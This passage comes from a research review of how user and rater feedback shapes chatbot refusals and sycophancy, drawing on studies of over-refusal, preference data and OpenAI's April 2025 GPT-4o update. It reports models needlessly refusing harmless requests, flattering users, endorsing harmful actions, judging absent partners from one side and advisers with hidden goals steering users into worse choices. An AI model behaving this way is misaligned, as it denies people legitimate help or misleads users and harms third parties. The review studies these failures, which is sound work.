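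The participants did not know for certain which answers were false. Their average accuracy rating was 3.5 across both kinds of answer, which implies a rating of about 3.1 for the hallucinations, near the middle of the scale. People can reasonably prefer an answer that may be right to no answer. The researchers had also chosen the questions, so participants lost little from either a refusal or a falsehood. If only those losses mattered, their preferences should have been weak. They strongly disliked refusals, which suggests that they valued a definite reply for its own sake.

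Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 in the groups that saw two refusals, but made no clear difference in those that saw four. Nahar and colleagues also asked participants to evaluate the system overall at the end of the session, and found no significant difference between the groups. A developer would see a large penalty for refusing in ratings of each reply, but might see none in an overall rating at the end.

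### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev studied people who had typed their own requests into working chatbots, and measured whether a refusal made them less likely to continue. Simply comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. Comparing nearly identical requests avoids this, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and chance therefore helps to decide which of the requests they refuse. The method works as follows:

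1. Take conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and keep those whose opening message gets more than a very low risk score from a moderation tool.
2. Have a language model label the chatbot's first reply as a refusal or not, and record whether the user then sends another message.
3. Convert each opening message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a computer can find similar messages.
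4. Use these numbers and the risk score to estimate how likely the model was to refuse each request, and how likely the user was to continue after a refusal or an answer.
5. Combine the estimates, giving more weight to answered conversations that closely resemble the refused ones, to work out how many refused users would have continued if the model had answered.

The quantity of interest is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1].$$

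Here $T = 1$ means that the model refused, $Y(1)$ is 1 if the user would continue after a refusal and 0 if not, and $Y(0)$ is defined the same way for an answer. Only one of the two outcomes happens in each conversation, so the other has to be estimated from similar conversations. For example, one request for the plot of a cartoon episode about hypnosis appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4, which refused nine times and complied once.

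The adjustment made a large difference for some models. In the raw data for Koala-13b, an open chatbot from 2023, users who were refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue. After the adjustment, the gap was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Kireyev applied the method to 19 pairings of a model with a set of conversations, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would continue, by between 2.9 percentage points (GPT-4o on a risky set of prompts) and 17.4 (the March 2023 version of GPT-4). The other six showed no clear effect. The models with the strictest safeguards were often the hardest to measure. Llama-2-13b-chat, for example, refused 68 percent of its risky prompts, often so predictably that there were few answers to compare with the refusals.

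The method treats refusals of similar prompts as random, an assumption that can fail. If people who try to trick the model use a phrase that the numbers don't capture, and that phrase makes refusal more likely, the estimate will wrongly attribute their departures to refusals when these people are also unusually quick to leave. Kireyev calculated how strong such a hidden factor would need to be. To overturn the result in six of the 13 combinations, it would have to more than triple the odds of refusal between matched conversations. The results for the other seven are less secure. LMSYS users could also change how random the model's replies were, and the public data don't record their settings.

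Some people appear in the data many times, so the results are less certain than if each conversation came from a different person. GPT-3.5-turbo's refusals seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue, but once Kireyev allowed for repeat users, the margin of error ran from a 5.9-point fall to a 22.2-point rise. Much of the apparent increase came from people who kept retrying. When someone continued after a refusal by this model, the next message was blank 41 percent of the time. A blank message made the model try again, and it often produced the content it had just refused.

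Whether a user continues a conversation after a refusal is a poor measure of satisfaction. Across the 13 combinations, 58 percent of the non-blank messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20 percent tried to pressure or trick the model into complying. Leaving is just as ambiguous, since the user may be annoyed, have accepted the refusal, or have given up a harmful plan. Kireyev's results also do not separate correct refusals from mistaken ones.

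In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reported an apparently different result from the same two collections. They used a language model to identify messages in which users praised or criticized the previous reply. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of the replies they sampled, and were about as common before criticism as before praise or a randomly chosen message. But users who leave after a refusal write no follow-up message, so this method misses them. The automatic labels were also unreliable. On conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, the language model correctly sorted only 55 percent of messages into praise, criticism or neither.

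Liu and colleagues also found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users praised the chatbot for answering inappropriate requests, sometimes to encourage it to go further. This praise, which may well have rewarded misses, is the clearest sign in any of these studies of the behaviour expected when people bear unequal shares of an error's costs. However, the finding rests on the researchers' reading of examples, and they did not report how common such praise was.

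Some users who meet a refusal may take their request to another chatbot. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to model how users decide whether to send a risky prompt and which response is best when some models may refuse. They found that proprietary models gave better responses but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. If users do switch chatbots to avoid refusals, a permissive developer will collect more of its ratings from people who came because its model rarely refuses. Those ratings would favour compliance more strongly than the ratings of chatbot users in general.

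### From users' reactions to a trained model

A vote on a website or an abandoned conversation changes a model only if a developer trains on it. Zheng and colleagues tested whether five public reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, ranked responses as their participants did. When the researchers added a malicious motive to a harmless-looking query, most of these models switched from favouring full or partial compliance to favouring flat or explained refusals, whereas the human participants had hardly reacted to the motive. The reward models also often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal, although participants liked it best. Preferences like theirs had evidently not carried over into these reward models. The models also disagreed with each other. On a second set of more openly harmful queries, two of them ranked full compliance first whatever the motive.

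The closest evidence on training itself comes from Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which chatbot replies would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. The model sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. The researchers tried to filter out the examples responsible, but the bias barely shrank.

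They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward. The Love reward had a weight of zero in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. In a live test, the second version received 9.7 percent more hearts than the first, and the third received 28 percent more. Both scored lower on safety than the first, by similar amounts.

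This experiment links users' reactions to a learned reward, and that reward to a less safe chatbot. But the safety score came from a model that Meta had trained to detect harmful replies, and a lower score does not necessarily mean fewer refusals. A chatbot could refuse just as often and give worse answers when it does respond. The extra reward also reduced safety's share of the total weight from 30 percent to 27 percent in the second version and 23 percent in the third. Adding any third goal might have affected safety, and Han and colleagues note that more effort spent on the Love reward leaves less for the other two. Training another version with an unrelated reward of the same weight would have helped to show whether the drop in safety came from the Love reward in particular or from adding a third goal.

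The hearts are also weak evidence that users resent refusals. Users gave them to only about one message in a thousand, often at the end of a friendly conversation or in chats where they sought companionship. A refusal without a heart therefore has the same label as nearly every other message. The reward model could have learned to penalize refusals just because they seldom sound affectionate.

If people with different stakes rated the same replies, their ratings would show only whether the stakes shift ratings. To test whether the stakes also make a chatbot refuse less, a developer would have to train one copy of a model on votes from people who want the answers and another on votes from people who would also bear the harm of misuse, then count how often each copy refuses harmful and harmless requests. None of these researchers made this comparison. If the first copy refused fewer harmful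 requests than the second, that would be evidence that the stakes had shifted the model. If it refused fewer harmless requests only, the users' votes would have corrected over-refusal, which safety training can cause.

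## Paid raters and the training of refusals

Paid annotators lose nothing when they approve a needless refusal, because someone else goes without the answer. They don't suffer from harmful answers either, so their personal stakes give them no reason to push models towards refusing too much or too little. If they do lean one way, the most likely cause is what their employer asks them to count. An employer who asks only which reply is more harmful has, in effect, ensured that annotators face no consequences for approving needless refusals.

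### Anthropic's two rating tasks

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes two tasks that Anthropic gave crowdworkers. In both, a worker typed messages to a language model, saw two replies at each turn, and picked one to continue the conversation. In the helpfulness task, the worker asked for help with something and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, the worker tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic then treated the less harmful reply as the better one in training.

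The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose its regular workers for the quality of their writing, not their labels. When the researchers later judged some of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time.

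Each task recorded one of the two errors. Workers who wanted help could vote against a needless refusal. Workers looking for harmful replies could not, because they chose the more harmful of two replies, and that was hardly ever one like "I can't answer that." Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, while models trained on a mixture learned from both. The balance between needless refusals and harmful replies therefore depended partly on how the developers, rather than the annotators, chose to mix the data.

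The harmlessness task also limited what the reward model could learn about good replies. Since the worker always continued from the more harmful reply, conversations got steadily worse, and the data contained many examples of bad behaviour but few thoughtful answers to difficult messages. Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised other developers to have workers pick the better reply.

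### Why the workers rewarded evasive answers

The models trained on both sets of data often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message they could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages. It says that asking workers simply to choose the more harmless reply "likely" produced much of the data favouring evasiveness. A footnote adds that the cause may also have been asking them for the more harmful reply at each step, as the earlier paper describes.

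The threshold model predicts the effect of such instructions. Suppose again that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and compare annotators who count the full harm of both errors with annotators who count only misses.

| Chance that the request is harmful | Prefer refusal, counting both costs | Prefer refusal, counting only misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 88 percent | 94 percent |
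| 1 percent | 29 percent | 52 percent |

On risky requests, the instruction makes little difference. On safe ones, it removes the push towards answering but leaves only a very weak push towards refusing. Helpfulness data can restore the push towards answering for ordinary requests, such as a recipe or a cover letter, but may not for safe requests that look dangerous if few people in the helpfulness task made any. Annotators who ignore false alarms can thus leave a model without guidance on these requests, but something else has to make it refuse them.

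Anthropic later changed the instructions for workers who compared its finished models, telling them to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent reply over the more evasive one when two replies were similarly harmless. Under the new instructions, the harmlessness scores of the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness fell in the later stages of training, and Bai and colleagues suspected that it was becoming more evasive. Its lead over a model trained only for helpfulness was also much smaller than in the earlier paper. The workers still had no personal use for the answers, so the new instructions, rather than their stakes, can explain why evasiveness now counted against a model. However, Anthropic had also switched to a different company's workers.

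The same researchers then replaced the human harmlessness labels with 182,831 comparisons made by a language model applying written principles. They kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The resulting chatbot was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. But it also started from a model that Anthropic had trained on harmless rewrites of harmful replies, and these rewrites were rarely evasive. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the change came from replacing the human labels and how much came from this earlier training.

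Instructions can also specify in advance which requests a model should refuse. For a comparison in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI used annotators who knew its content policies and had spent several months labelling similar requests. They rated four replies to each request from 1 to 7, giving a perfect refusal a 7 when refusal was the right response. These safety labels made up only about 1 percent of the reward model's data.

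### How often models make each error

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 language models whose weights anyone can download. It used four collections of test prompts, and another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table gives the results for five models on OR-Bench, which contains both harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and some harmful requests.

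The last two columns apply signal detection theory to these rates, counting any reply that was not unsafe as a successful block. Discrimination ($d'$) measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests. A negative criterion means the model leans towards refusing, and a positive criterion means it leans towards answering.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Discrimination ($d'$) | Criterion |
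|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 4.0 | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 4.4% | 4.5 | +0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 5.4 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 3.3 | +1.13 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 1.4 | −0.48 |

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B are fairly similar in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but one leans towards refusing and the other towards complying. Training on feedback from raters who bear different shares of an error's costs could produce this difference, but so could many other choices by the developers. Airavata refuses far more harmless requests than Llama-3-8B, even though it leans less towards refusing. Its main problem is that it can't distinguish the two kinds of request, and changing the raters' stakes would not fix that.

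Across the 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones ($r = -0.03$). If models differed only in how readily they refuse, those that refused more harmless requests would answer fewer harmful ones. A high rate of over-refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model's raters ignored false alarms.

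The refusal rates seem reliable, because a second judge model produced almost the same ones ($r = 0.99$). The two judges agreed much less about harmful answers ($r = 0.36$), and rates close to zero make the calculated columns imprecise. Llama-3-8B refused about 40 times as many of the harmless OR-Bench requests as the later and larger Llama-3.3-70B, which counts against Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that a family of models keeps its character from one generation to the next. All the models date from 2023 to early 2025, so these rates may not hold for the leading chatbots of late 2026.

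### Putting the missing cost back

A developer who knows that harmlessness labels leave out false alarms can add comparisons that include them. NVIDIA did this for a language model it released in December 2025. As *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains, the training data for the reward model included two kinds of preference pair:

- For a harmful prompt, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. To get unsafe responses, NVIDIA used jailbreak templates, or prompted models directly and kept the outputs that a safety classifier flagged.
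- For a safe prompt, the preferred response is a model's ordinary answer, which the classifier has checked for safety. The rejected response is a refusal, which NVIDIA produced by instructing a model to refuse.

Five openly available models wrote the candidate responses, and NVIDIA picked one pair at random for each prompt. No annotator compared the two responses, so nobody's personal stake could affect the choice. Pairing answers with refusals penalizes false alarms directly, and the mix of safe and harmful prompts helps determine how much each error counts.

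This moves the judgment to the classifier and to whoever sorted the prompts into safe and harmful. If a safe prompt is mislabeled as harmful, the reward model learns to prefer refusing it. Even if the prompt is labeled correctly, one of the five models might needlessly refuse it, and because a refusal is also safe, it could pass the classifier and become the preferred response.

The pairs show which errors NVIDIA wanted to penalize, but not how much the pairs changed the finished model. The same reward model also learned from human-annotated comparisons and LMArena votes. LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, so any fall in over-refusal could come partly from their votes.

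### False refusals without raters

Models can learn to refuse harmless requests even when no rater has compared responses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) took base models, which have had no training as assistants, and trained them directly on example replies, without a reward model. The training data included 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests with refusals. Each refusal combined a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with an explanation of what was wrong with the request. Kim and Kim then varied these two parts while keeping the harmful requests the same.

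The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmless and harmful requests after each kind of training. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, and the harmful ones come from a test called MaliciousInstruct.

| Form of the refusals in training | Complied with harmless requests | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then explanation | 39% | 2% |
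| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 4% |
| Stock statement alone | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then explanation | 55% | 2% |
| Explanation, then stock statement | 60% | 4% |
| Explanation alone | 71% | 6% |

Removing the statement cut false refusals from 61 to 29 percent of the harmless requests. It raised compliance with harmful requests by four percentage points on this test and not at all on another, AdvBench. Three other models showed the same pattern. Every version of the training data contained refusals of the same harmful requests, so the difference in false refusals can't come from a different view of the costs.

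The damage seems to come from repetition. Kim and Kim blame the refusal statement, but the polite opening, which refuses nothing, did almost as much damage. If every reply to a harmful request starts with the same words, a model can learn to produce those words whenever an alarming term appears, regardless of what the user wants.

In a further test, the researchers added the statement only to replies to requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests about shooting fell from 88 to 72 percent, while it stayed at 88 to 90 percent in models trained with the statement on other words. The result was much less clear for "money". Compliance with harmless money requests fell from 60 to 36 percent when the statement accompanied that word, but it also fell to 42 percent when the statement accompanied any of the other words. Each word had only 50 test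 requests, so the six-point difference amounts to three requests.

Harmless wording in the training requests can have a similar effect. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful training requests and removed only the harmful part. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help opening the cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4 percent of these harmless requests. After training on refusals of the harmful originals, mixed with general examples, it refused 71 percent. The rate fell to 45 percent when the researchers reworded the harmless requests to resemble the originals less.

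The researchers then replaced about 22,000 general examples with 248 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones, each paired with a helpful answer. The model's refusal rate fell from 96 to 1 percent on school mathematics problems and from nearly 100 to 59 percent on difficult OR-Bench requests. The model also became somewhat less safe, as the share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 1.4 to 8.0 percent on one test and by two to three percentage points on two others.

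These examples resemble NVIDIA's pairs for safe prompts, since both teach a model to answer requests it might otherwise refuse. They work partly by showing the model that a particular request is harmless and partly by penalizing the refusal. The experiments cannot separate these two effects.

Both experiments probably exaggerate how often finished chatbots refuse harmless requests. The standard version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained as an assistant, refused only 4 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts in the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, compared with 61 percent in Kim and Kim's worst case. The two studies used different judges, and Kim and Kim also counted partial or overcautious answers as refusals, but most of the gap probably comes from Meta's much more extensive training. Finished models still make similar errors. Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means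 stopping a program, and Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish.

### What inconsistent raters do to the labels

The evidence suggests that careless or uncertain raters make over-refusal less likely. Ghafouri and colleagues found that greater inconsistency among annotators was associated with lower harm ratings ($r = -0.65$), so inconsistent annotators make the labels more permissive overall. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed 18.6 percent of the majority verdicts on harm. A developer who removed them would probably get a more cautious model, which might refuse more harmless requests.

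Ghafouri and colleagues measure inconsistency by comparing how much an annotator's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen requests. But requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so an annotator who carefully separates mild cases from serious ones may look less consistent than one who rates them all as very harmful. This could account for part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

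### How much of over-refusal comes from cost shares

None of these studies varied the share of an error's costs that annotators bore and then counted the model's false refusals, so there is no sound basis for putting a percentage on the effect. The best evidence for an effect comes from Anthropic's early chatbot. Its annotators judged harm without having to consider the downside of an unhelpful reply, and its developers blamed the resulting labels for its evasiveness. But this imbalance came from the instructions, and nothing suggests that the annotators' personal stakes added to it. Many of the evasive replies were also responses to messages that deserved some kind of refusal, so not all of them were false refusals.

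When models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, repeated phrases and misleading cues are better supported as causes than raters who ignore false alarms. Those phrases and cues produced large changes in false refusals even when no rater compared any responses. The threshold model predicts that raters who ignore false alarms push only weakly towards refusal when they can see that a request is safe.

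Who bears the costs of an error may still matter indirectly, by affecting which training data is collected. Workers whose only task is to provoke harm have little reason to write harmless requests that look dangerous, and without such requests a model can more easily mistake an alarming word for a sign of harmful purpose. The developer decides whether to collect them, so over-refusal may depend more on what a needless refusal costs the developer than on what it costs the annotator.

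## Advice that pleases the user at someone else's expense

A man tells a chatbot that he left his sister to look after their sick mother alone for a week, and that she has stopped answering his messages. The chatbot can tell him that he deserved a break or suggest that he apologize. He rates the answer, and his sister never sees it. If he did nothing wrong, criticizing him is a false alarm, and he feels it at once. If he behaved badly, approving of what he did is a miss, and his sister bears much of the harm.

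A snoop who wants someone else's deleted messages knows what he plans to do with them, but a brother in a dispute with his sister may sincerely believe that he was in the right, and the chatbot has only his account to go on. Bad advice may also hurt the brother himself, if his sister eventually stops seeing him because of it.

Hindsight feedback, in which people rate advice after seeing its results, can account for harm that the user suffers later, but not for harm that stays with the other person. Suppose again that a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, and that the brother gives his sister's losses a tenth of the weight he gives his own. If the whole cost of a miss falls on her, he counts it as 0.9 and prefers criticism only when the chance that he was in the wrong is above 53 percent. If 6 of the 9 fall on her and 3 fall on him some months later, his threshold depends on when he rates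 the answer. If he rates it immediately and ignores the future, he counts only 0.6, and his threshold is about 63 percent. If he rates it after the damage has reached him, he counts 3.6, and his threshold drops to 22 percent, much closer to the correct 10 percent.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three collections of text:

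- 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice, for which they also had answers written by people;
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community decides who was in the wrong, all of them posts where it blamed the writer;
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent some documents or copying a supervisor's signature.

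On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They cleared the writer in 51 percent of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful actions. On the general advice requests, their rate was 48 percent higher than the human rate of 39 percent. The 48 seems to be in percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from 39 percent. That would put the models near 87 percent.

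For the advice requests and the harmful actions, the rates cover only answers that explicitly affirmed or rejected what the user did. The typical model did so in 885 of its 3,027 advice answers. Most answers took no explicit position, so the rates don't show that chatbots approve of nearly everything people tell them.

The 51 percent figure from Reddit shows that models often miss wrongdoing that the community saw, but it does not show that they favour whoever is asking. According to the preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told the models to reply to these posts with only a verdict. A model that picked one of the two verdicts at random would also clear about half of the writers. The advice requests are better evidence of favouritism, because people answered the same questions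 and affirmed far less often than the models did.

A more direct test would have the model judge the same conflict as told by each side. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe such a test in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, taken from the benchmark in *ELEPHANT* (2025). It uses Reddit posts in which the community judged the writer not at fault, and retells them from the other person's point of view. A model that finds neither narrator at fault is siding with whoever tells the story.

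### What approval does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. In each case, the community had blamed the writer, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either approved of the writer's actions or agreed with the community, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

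In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version to approve of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and another to be more critical.

The table gives the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a critical one. Participants answered on seven-point scales, except for trust, which they rated from 0 to 7.

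| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
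| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In relative terms, approval raised participants' sense of being in the right by roughly 62, 43 and 25 percent in the three experiments. It reduced their willingness to apologize, take the initiative or change their behaviour by roughly 28, 21 and 10 percent. Yet they rated the quality of the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher. In the experiment that varied tone and in the live chat, they also reported 6 to 8 percent more trust in the AI's ability and 6 to 9 percent more in its integrity, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return.

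Neither a warm tone nor the stated author made a clear difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants gave lower ratings to a reply they believed came from an AI, but it influenced their judgment of the quarrel just as much.

These results measure what participants said they intended to do, not what happened to the other person. Nobody asked the relative or flatmate whether they received an apology. The closest evidence comes from the messages participants wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent of participants who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approving replies. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or discuss their perspective.

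In the live chat, moreover, no outside judge decided who had been in the wrong. Participants had to choose a conflict that resembled one of four examples, but some may not have owed anyone an apology. For those people, the chatbot's criticism was mistaken, and nothing was lost if an approving chat left them less willing to make amends. The experiments also lacked a neutral reply. Participants may have preferred approval partly because they disliked criticism, in which case they would also have preferred a neutral reply to a critical one.

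People evidently don't need a real stake in a quarrel to prefer a reply that takes their side, which suggests that they don't prefer approval only because someone else bears the harm. Participants who imagined the quarrels had no relationship to lose and no real sister to hurt, but they favoured the approving replies at least as strongly as people who were discussing their own lives. This comparison is loose because the quarrels and replies differed between the experiments.

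The reply also changes what the rater believes. If a chatbot persuades someone that they did nothing wrong, they will consider its answer accurate. In the threshold model, this lowers the rater's estimate of the probability of harm, whatever share of the cost they count. A brother who cared as much about his sister as about himself could still give a thumbs-up to an answer that had convinced him she was being unreasonable. To separate this effect from the rater's tendency to discount costs to others, researchers could show the same replies to the user, the other person and people with no part in the quarrel, and ask them all who was in the wrong and which reply is better.

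### Harm the user regrets and harm the user never feels

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how users rate conversations that may lead them to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that are not their own, or act against their own values. They used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude for these risks. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but severe cases were more frequent when people discussed relationships and lifestyle.

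The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was well below average in conversations with signs, often including regret, that users had already acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own. In a related group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to partners, former partners or relatives, and then told Claude things like "it wasn't me" or "I regretted it instantly".

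This is what we would expect if harm reaches users after a delay, since they approve of the advice until they feel the harm and then rate it lower. But when users had come to hold false beliefs and acted on them, their ratings stayed above average, and most still held those beliefs. Later ratings don't correct for the harm if users never connect it with the advice.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes a similar result in which the user was the only person harmed. Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective that conflicted with the interests of the people they advised. Participants' odds of choosing an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful because they did not notice the harm.

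There is less evidence about harm to absent people. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude, after hearing one side, called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. Some users ended relationships because of these judgments. The advice may have been right if the partner was abusive, but otherwise the partner lost a relationship because of a judgment they had no chance to answer, and a satisfied user would have no reason to change a thumbs-up later. The researchers had no information from the partners, so they could not count how often this happened.

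The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask a chatbot to judge their partner may rate more generously than other users. The high approval rates show that users do not dislike these conversations, but not that they prefer them to better advice on the same problem.

### Whose choices favour agreement

Comparisons between two answers to the same message avoid that problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. A language model scored how much each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, and subtracted the share in which they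 preferred the one that agreed less.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors who typed their own prompts | +8.6 points | +19.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers who acted as the user | +10.6 points | +14.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | +3.3 points | −2.3 points |

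Across all claims, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the Arena's visitors did. But when the user made a moral or interpersonal claim that was wrong, the crowdworkers showed almost no preference for the more agreeable answer, while the visitors favoured it even more than they did overall. As the stakes of a claim rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among the visitors and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among the crowdworkers.

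Unequal stakes would produce this pattern. A person asking on their own behalf has more feelings to protect than a crowdworker playing a part. But the three groups did not judge the same answers. The Arena usually compares two different models, whereas the other datasets have their own prompts, answers and instructions. An Arena visitor who prefers the stronger model's answer may happen to choose a more agreeable one. Many moral claims also don't involve anyone outside the conversation.

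Raters may also prefer advice that is kinder but no more one-sided. *ELEPHANT* compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. A chatbot can tell the brother that a week of caring for a parent sounds exhausting and still suggest that he call his sister. Rewarding warmth alone would do her little harm, as long as the model did not learn to express warmth by agreeing with users.

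### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI has given this timeline:

- On Thursday 24 April, it began the rollout, and it finished the next day.
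- Over the weekend, it monitored early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.
- Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage.
- On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the launch, the standard automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. OpenAI launched despite the testers' concerns because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

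OpenAI's A/B tests could not have provided an independent check on the reward, because they look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which all come from people using the chatbot for themselves. If these users overlook harm to someone else when they rate an answer in training, they will overlook it again when they try the finished model. The testers' job was to judge the model's behaviour, not to get help with their own quarrels. That may be why they noticed something that didn't show up in the A/B results, though OpenAI doesn't describe what struck them as wrong.

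OpenAI suspected that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had combined with the update's other changes to make the model more sycophantic, although each change had looked beneficial by itself. It said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Measuring the ratings' contribution would require training otherwise identical models with and without them, and OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

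The episode also provides little evidence about harm to third parties. OpenAI's stated concerns were mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, which mainly affect the user. A model that fuels anger can also hurt the person the user is angry with, but that person does not rate the response.

### Experiments that reward users' approval

Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions comes closer to isolating the signal, because its chatbots differed only in the weight of the reward for hearts. Han and colleagues found some of the largest increases in hearts in conversations about relationships, role-play and companionship. The models given the extra reward also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without it.

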